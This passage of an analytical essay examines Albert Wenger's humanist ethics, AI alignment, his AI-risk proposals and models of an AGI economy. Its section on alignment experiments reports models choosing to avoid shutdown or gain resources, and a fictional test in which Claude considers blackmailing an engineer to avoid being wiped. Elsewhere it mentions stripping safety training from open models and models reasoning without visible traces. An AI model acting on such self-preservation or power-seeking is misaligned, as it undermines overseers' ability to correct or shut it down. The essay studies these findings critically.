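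In a postscript, Wenger asked Claude whether artificial intelligences hold values as humans do. Claude replied that it recognises and represents values but isn't personally committed to them as a human would be. If accurate, this would be a problem for shared governance, which depends on commitment when the rules become inconvenient. But a model's description of itself is weak evidence, since its training also shapes what it writes about itself.

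The framing leaves open how much say people and machines would each have. Software is easy to copy, so if every running copy of a model counted as a person with a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win any election.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued over whether humanity should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei said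 AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Wenger's reasoning supports Amodei's distinction. Passengers agree on what a car is for, and accident statistics show how well it drives, so people can delegate the driving without giving up a decision about values. Distributing an economy's resources does involve decisions about values. Mills notes that Amodei, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Even if the systems derived their judgments from human values, as Amodei added, they would be settling conflicts that Wenger leaves to governance. The executives disagree about how much humans should delegate, but Wenger goes further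 than they do by expecting machines to be among those who decide.

### Would a more intelligent machine have better values?

People can share governance with machines only if the machines are willing. NPR's *the ethics of the singularity* (2015) discusses whether people could persuade superintelligent machines that humans matter, and expresses the hope that machines smarter than people might also be more reasonable. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, gives a reason to doubt that hope. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding to manipulate people who stood in its way. A machine might therefore learn humanist values from human behaviour, as Wenger hopes, without adopting them.

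The thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that the systems people train will have arbitrary goals. It lends some support to Wenger's interest in good examples, because if intelligence doesn't supply good values, they have to come from somewhere else. But it challenges his claim that knowledge gives values an objective basis, because the paperclip maker could agree that knowledge makes it powerful and still see no reason to accept any responsibility.

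A machine could also follow all three principles of Wenger's universal moral core for its own purposes. It would avoid absorbing states (such as being switched off for good), mobilize resources, and keep looking for mistakes in its plans. Bostrom argues that aims like these are useful for nearly any final goal, which is a large part of why he considers superintelligence dangerous. Wenger means the principles to protect humanity, but a machine will apply them that way only if it already cares about humanity.

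Machines may not need to share human values to be safe. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". If so, the example people set for machines would matter somewhat less. But Wenger asks for more than following instructions, since he wants machines to help make the decisions.

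### What models have learned from examples

Researchers can now test part of Wenger's question on language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model, varying the text about AI in each version's training data. For two versions, about 1 percent of the training text was extra synthetic documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well. The team gave the models 4,174 scenarios with a choice of two actions. The bad action would help an AI pursue many different goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The scenarios came in two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in only one.

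| What the model read | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and reports of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect carried over to new situations. It also persisted after all four models had gone through the same later training in helpfulness and safety. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with good examples then chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, so models don't simply copy whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make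 bad behaviour easier for later training to target, although they also found that some ways of adding such text did lasting harm.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied larger models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more such examples to about 1 percent. The team matched that last result with one twenty-eighth as much text by training on conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma. This training also produced the best results on a broader test of misconduct.

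In another experiment, the team used fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

One of the team's transcripts comes close to what Wenger means by alignment. A model learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. After the advice training, the model considers blackmail but rejects it and accepts the decision, reasoning that the company's new leaders have different priorities and a right to act on them.

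Wenger should welcome the finding that giving reasons teaches more than giving examples alone, since he wants people to justify their ideas and not just pass them on. But NPR's essay says that people have no more right to indoctrinate intelligent machines than to dominate other people. If Claude is close to being a new human, its trainers need to defend its training as education, which is difficult when they choose both the reasons and the conclusion.

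Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. Lindsey (2026), at the same company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an admirable written argument may reveal less about why a model acted as it did.

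These experiments varied the text about AIs that models were given, not how humans behave, and Wenger worries about slaughterhouses and discrimination. Models learn about those mostly from text, including denunciations of factory farming as well as advertisements for chicken. A model also has to take an example as applying to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, so Claude could easily learn that humans eat pigs without concluding that AIs may exploit humans. A direct test of Wenger's claim would train models on texts that differ only in how humans treat weaker beings, then compare how the models treat the weak.

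The results weaken the practical case for teaching by example. If a developer can change a model's conduct by adding a small share of invented stories to its training data, reforming agriculture is a slow way to influence machines. Animal suffering is a better reason to reform it, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

### Would machines be responsible for humans?

If responsibility follows from power, and machines come to have more knowledge and power than people, Wenger's premises make them responsible for humans as humans are for whales. That offers limited comfort, because whales have no say in what humans decide about them. Mills reports that Musk expects humans to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, and machines could keep humans that way while still meeting their responsibility for them.

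Wenger can resist the comparison. Whales have no knowledge in his sense, while humans would have some, though less than the machines. If the ability to create and use knowledge is a threshold, everyone above it has the same rights, just as a physicist gets no more votes than anyone else. More powerful members would still have greater duties, as elected officials do towards citizens. But citizens can remove officials, whereas a superintelligence would stay accountable only if it chose to or if people kept some means of stopping it. Wenger's account of alignment depends heavily on the superintelligence being "willing" to fulfil its duties.

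People also need to understand enough to take part. Castro quotes Harari's fear that in five, ten or twenty years humans will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The Riemann proof offers some hope. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and nobody could have read it all. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can trust a proof they can't follow if they understand how the checking works. No such check exists for deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir or leave it to the people and animals living there. On Wenger's view none could, because it would need the formula he says doesn't exist. For decisions like that, people would have to understand the machine's case well enough to argue with it.

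## What does the framework recommend about AI risk and the AI economy?

Wenger complains that philosophers, unlike scientists, don't discard their bad ideas. In *The Imperative for Moral Progress in the Face of Technological Acceleration*, a post on Continuations, he argues that moral progress has therefore stalled while technology has raced ahead, a combination he calls incredibly dangerous. He quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology".

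In the last of his *From Is to Ought* posts on Continuations, Wenger argues that nobody has found a reliable way to mark discarded moral ideas as permanently false. Hardly anyone now defends slavery or the divine right of kings, but he says such ideas are only "not currently" acceptable in politics. As evidence, he cites growing support for autocratic government in the United States.

This reply compares what scientists believe with what voters believe. Philosophers still teach Aristotle's defence of slavery, but almost none accept it. Many members of the public, meanwhile, reject well-established science about vaccines or evolution. Scientific rejections aren't permanent either, since geologists dismissed continental drift for decades before accepting it. Wenger himself holds that critical inquiry keeps every conclusion open to challenge, so he is asking for more certainty in morality than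 he could get in physics.

Wenger is right that moral mistakes are harder to notice than engineering ones. A machine built on a false theory doesn't work, but a society can prosper for centuries on a false moral idea because the people who suffer from it have no power to correct it. Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that some mechanisms nevertheless push societies consistently towards moral improvement, and that good institutions add to this pressure. Even if Sauer is right, Wenger's warning still applies because these mechanisms could be too slow. Abolition took generations, while AI has changed greatly within a few years.

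### What he proposed in 2023

Wenger's main posts on AI risk date from 2023. In the third part of *Thinking About AI*, published on Continuations that spring, he considered the possibility that a superintelligence would pursue its own goals and remove humans as an obstacle. He didn't think this was certain and saw a good chance that such a machine would be benevolent, but he held that any real chance of extinction calls for caution.

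There was a petition at the time for a six-month pause in research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had blogged about superintelligence for two decades, wanted to shut the work down completely and threaten to destroy anyone who continued it. Wenger rejected both ideas because countries had failed to cooperate against more obvious threats, and because he didn't want governments to control computing infrastructure, including shipments of the chips that AI developers use.

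Wenger proposed a well-funded effort to build a benign superintelligence, probably with government money. Developers were training models on text from the web and then correcting them with human feedback. He compared this to letting a child grow up without moral guidance and expecting a few reprimands to produce a well-behaved adult. He wanted a model to learn from a large body of moral reasoning before it read everything else. Someone would have to choose those texts, and Wenger said this was why his book emphasizes humanism so heavily.

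Tice and colleagues' results support early moral teaching, but they added their stories of well-behaved AIs to ordinary web text, so they didn't test whether moral reasoning has to come first. Kutasov and colleagues also got large improvements in models already trained on web text, so late moral teaching looks less hopeless than Wenger's comparison suggests.

He also wanted to "harden our civilization" against asteroids, epidemics, nuclear war and other extreme threats. For example, he suggested building many more chip factories, ideally much smaller ones, so that the world would not depend on a few.

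Some weeks later, in Continuations' *Artificial Intelligence Existential Risk Dilemmas*, Wenger described three ways that warnings about extinction could backfire:

- If nothing terrible happens soon, people may dismiss the danger for years. Climate scientists had this problem while the oceans absorbed most of the extra heat.
- People who worry about algorithmic bias and inequality may see talk of extinction as a distraction, so experts who should be allies end up dismissing the threat.
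- Leading companies such as OpenAI may use the fear to win regulation that slows their competitors. Facebook, he says, accepted much privacy regulation because smaller companies would find it harder to comply.

Wenger recommended continuing to warn about extinction in measured terms, while acknowledging the other risks and watching for anticompetitive moves. He still put survival first, because people have to be alive to deal with inequality. Although he rejected Yudkowsky's policy, he was glad that Yudkowsky took an uncompromising position, because it made concern about extinction seem more reasonable to everyone else.

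### Less privacy instead of more control

By late 2023 Wenger thought both main camps in the debate were making serious mistakes, as he explained in his Continuations post *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*. The investor Marc Andreessen had dismissed critics of AI as luddites. In response, Wenger cited research showing that language models could widen access to pandemic agents. Other researchers had cheaply removed the safety training from a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, were public.

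Wenger objected to leaving AI to a few regulated companies because this would concentrate market power and because their pursuit of profit fits poorly with safety. His deeper objection was that governments would have to stop people from publishing capable models, then decide who could buy faster chips, then decide who could use new algorithms. AI affects all of computing, so he expected these controls to spread much further than those on nuclear weapons research.

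His alternative is a "post privacy world", in which most information about people would be public by default. Others could then easily discover someone building a biological weapon in a basement before it was released, and aligned superintelligences would help detect such threats. Wenger bases the case on entropy, which he says makes the ability to destroy always grow faster than the ability to build. Entropy doesn't settle whether vaccines can keep up with engineered viruses, though it does explain why breaking a vase is easier than making one.

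He anticipated the objection that this would also require an extremely powerful state. He grew up in a small community where neighbours checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day, and concluded that people can watch over each other without a state doing it. He accepted that the world is far from ready. Societies would first have to protect people much better from the consequences of disclosure, and would eventually have to do so everywhere people have free access to powerful technology. Places that refused would need draconian controls instead.

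The comparison with a village leaves out enforcement. Neighbours may notice the weapon in the basement, but somebody has to stop the person building it. Villages can also be hard on people with unusual opinions. Critical inquiry depends on such people, and many of them need some privacy while their ideas are half-formed. Wenger's proposal could therefore help humanity avoid an absorbing state while damaging the critical process, and he has no formula for weighing the two. The proposal also could not protect anyone from the first misaligned superintelligence, since it relies on aligned ones to keep watch. Wenger thought aligned superintelligences would be extremely hard to build, but possible.

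His short-term proposals were more modest. AI companies would have to disclose what they trained their models on and what the training cost, and anyone selling an AI service, such as therapy, would have to name the models it uses. Companies would also have to let outside developers connect to their models. He wanted a temporary, voluntary moratorium on much larger open models, which he thought could work because few organisations could afford to train them.

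Wenger was already arguing against privacy in 2018. He doesn't withdraw that argument in his 2025 and 2026 posts on values and the AI economy, although they focus on moral philosophy, competition and redistribution.

### Can an economy grow without creating jobs?

Many technology investors expect AI to create as much work as it removes. Fortune (2026) reported that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". George accuses the pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do leaves less for people. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz adds that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without catastrophic job losses.

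Wenger had already replied to this kind of argument in *The Magic Employment Fallacy* on Continuations. He agrees that automation has produced growth and new jobs in the past, but denies that it always must. He imagines the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes anything without human help, including more replicators. With one, people could keep thinking of new things to make, and the economy could grow enormously without employing anyone. He finds it ironic that entrepreneurs, who try to do things that have never worked before, rely so heavily on the past on this question.

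The replicator shows that growth without jobs is possible, not that it is likely. Wenger also allows that some work may survive, since people may pay for handmade goods or human service because a person provides them. He calls such work "human qua human" jobs, a term he credits to Yochai Benkler.

### A model of the AGI economy

In 2026 Wenger worked with Claude to build a computer model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he published alongside *Modeling The AGI Economy* on Continuations. He believed that whether most people benefited would depend on two policies, keeping markets competitive and maintaining people's purchasing power. Optimists about AI tend to look at falling costs and pessimists at falling wages, so he wanted a general equilibrium model, in which wages, prices, profits and savings all affect each other.

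AI's share of the tasks in this economy rises from 30 percent towards a chosen level over 40 periods, and people do the rest. Nearly everything can become cheap if AI and human labour can easily replace each other. Otherwise, labour remains essential and holds back growth.

The number of competing firms determines how far prices exceed costs. Wenger uses a standard assumption called Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce given what its rivals produce. If demand falls by 1 percent whenever the price rises by 1 percent, two identical firms would charge twice their costs, while thirty would charge only about 3 percent above cost.

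The redistribution comes from a negative income tax, which takes the same percentage of everyone's income and pays the money back in equal amounts:

net income = (1 − tax rate) × income + tax rate × average income

Take a tax rate of 40 percent and an average income of $50,000. Someone who earns nothing receives $20,000, someone who earns $50,000 breaks even, and someone who earns $200,000 keeps $140,000. Households add part of what they keep to their capital, and richer households save a larger part. If the poorest person here saves 5 percent and the richest 30 percent, they save $1,000 and $42,000. The richest person has seven times the income but adds 42 times as much capital, so inequality compounds unless policy counteracts it. (The dollar amounts and savings rates are illustrations, not Wenger's.)

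Wenger describes four scenarios, all with high automation:

| Scenario | Firms | Negative income tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dystopia | 2 | None | Output soars, but inequality keeps rising and the poorest tenth can buy less than before |
| Competition Only | 30 | None | Prices fall sharply and the poorest do better than in the dystopia, but inequality still compounds |
| Redistribution Only | 2 | 40% | Inequality falls, but prices stay high |
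| AI Utopia | Many | Moderate | Prices fall, inequality stays low and the poorest tenth can buy more |

Wenger concludes that neither competition nor redistribution is enough alone. Firms that face no competition keep the savings from automation as profit, and people whose labour has lost its value can't afford even cheap goods without redistribution.

Wenger's tax equation suggests that redistribution alone could do more than he says. If profits count as their owners' income, a person with no earnings receives 40 percent of an average income that includes the monopolists' profits. Higher prices then raise the payment as well as the cost of living, so monopoly hurts this person mainly because monopolists produce less. Competition matters more to people who still live on wages. It also matters politically, because a government may struggle to tax two companies that dominate the economy. Wenger's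 model taxes all income alike, though he notes that governments now tax labour more heavily than capital.

Wenger presents the model as a way to build intuition, not as a forecast, and warns that it may contain bugs and is "entirely vibe coded", meaning that AI wrote the program. Its results follow closely from its assumptions. If the rich save more and two firms can hold prices up, inequality will grow and prices will stay high. The model makes Wenger's reasoning explicit, but it is weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

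Both policies fit his humanism. He treats competition between firms as a form of critical inquiry, in which companies with bad products shrink just as bad theories lose support. However, he thinks digital markets do this poorly. If two companies supplied nearly all AI, few rivals could expose their mistakes, and critics might have to use the same companies' systems to look for those mistakes. Redistribution gives people the economic freedom to take part in the knowledge loop. Someone with no other income, for example, can't leave a job to spend a year learning mathematics.

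### Where an economist agrees and disagrees

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy in which AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes competitive markets, so his analysis already includes the competition Wenger wants.

Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Workers can then earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If $30,000 of computing a year could do an accountant's job, no employer would pay an accountant more than that, however rich the economy became.

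Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people together perform fewer than 10²⁸. The world's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

Restrepo and Wenger agree that competition won't keep labour's share of income from collapsing, but they differ on what happens to wages. Wenger worries that falling wages will leave people unable to take part in the economy, while Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, he imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing exactly what they used to. Since they could earn their old wages there, workers as a group can't earn less than that in an efficient economy with AGI.

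The proof assumes competitive markets, which gives Wenger another reason to want them. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply. His result is about the total, so some workers can still lose. If better algorithms arrive suddenly, wages in some occupations will drop just as suddenly.

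Since most income would go to the owners of computing power, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas favours something like a sovereign wealth fund, which would give people a stake in capital. Imas thinks this would maintain demand and wouldn't discourage investment the way a tax on AI companies might. Wenger lists broader ownership among the policies his model leaves out. Broader ownership would directly address the source of compounding inequality, because poorer households would also own capital that grows.

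Restrepo argues that once AI can do research, the pace of discovery depends on computing power rather than the number of scientists, which raises a harder problem for Wenger. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Most people freed by a basic income to do science wouldn't be missed either. The Knowledge Age would then have to be worthwhile for what learning and discovery do for the people involved, even if machines could make the same discoveries faster. Art and literature may hold up better, since Restrepo includes them among the work that might stay with humans.

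Wenger's policies also depend on governments that can carry them out, and he has become more pessimistic about that prospect. In *What Now?*, a 2026 Continuations post about politics, he admits that after more than a decade of talks, posts and a book he "didn't make a dent". He recommits himself to the Knowledge Age and wants to build a movement on the principle that knowledge ultimately underpins power, but he warns that the present regression could last for generations. In 2023 he wrote that superintelligence would arrive sooner than people had thought, so it could come before governments are able to carry out his policies.

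### Which recommendations need the humanism?

Utilitarians, who judge policies by their effect on total wellbeing, could accept most of this programme because extinction would end all future human wellbeing, monopolies reduce output, and an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. Liberal egalitarians, who want equal liberties and a fair deal for the worst off, could support competition and redistribution on grounds of fairness. Neither group would have to believe that knowledge is the basis of values. Nor is that belief needed to support disclosure rules and access for outside developers, which are familiar ways to limit market power.

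A utilitarian might accept the loss of privacy if the danger were great enough, but many liberals would probably refuse to give up a basic liberty. Wenger's humanism supports both sides, since its values include both survival and criticism.

His humanism does more to determine what form redistribution should take. A government that only wanted to maintain people's incomes could guarantee everybody a job. Wenger would object that jobs use up the attention he wants to free. Some egalitarians would attach conditions to public support, and the philosopher John Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu had no claim to public funds. Wenger would pay the surfers, because he wants everyone to have the chance to contribute.

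Wenger would also want society to encourage learning and criticism, even if people were perfectly content spending their freed time on AI entertainment. A utilitarian might see nothing wrong with spending it that way. A liberal egalitarian might object that the state shouldn't favour one way of life, but an unconditional income doesn't force anybody to live as Wenger hopes.

Wenger's view of machines would change the economics most of all. In Restrepo's model, AI is capital that households own. If neohumans have human rights, as Wenger argues in his book, owning one would be slavery, and much of the income that Restrepo assigns to the owners of computing power might belong to the machines. Governments would then tax neohumans to support biological humans, and would have to decide whether neohumans could also claim a basic income. A utilitarian would first ask whether the machines can feel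 anything, which Wenger's test of knowledge leaves out.
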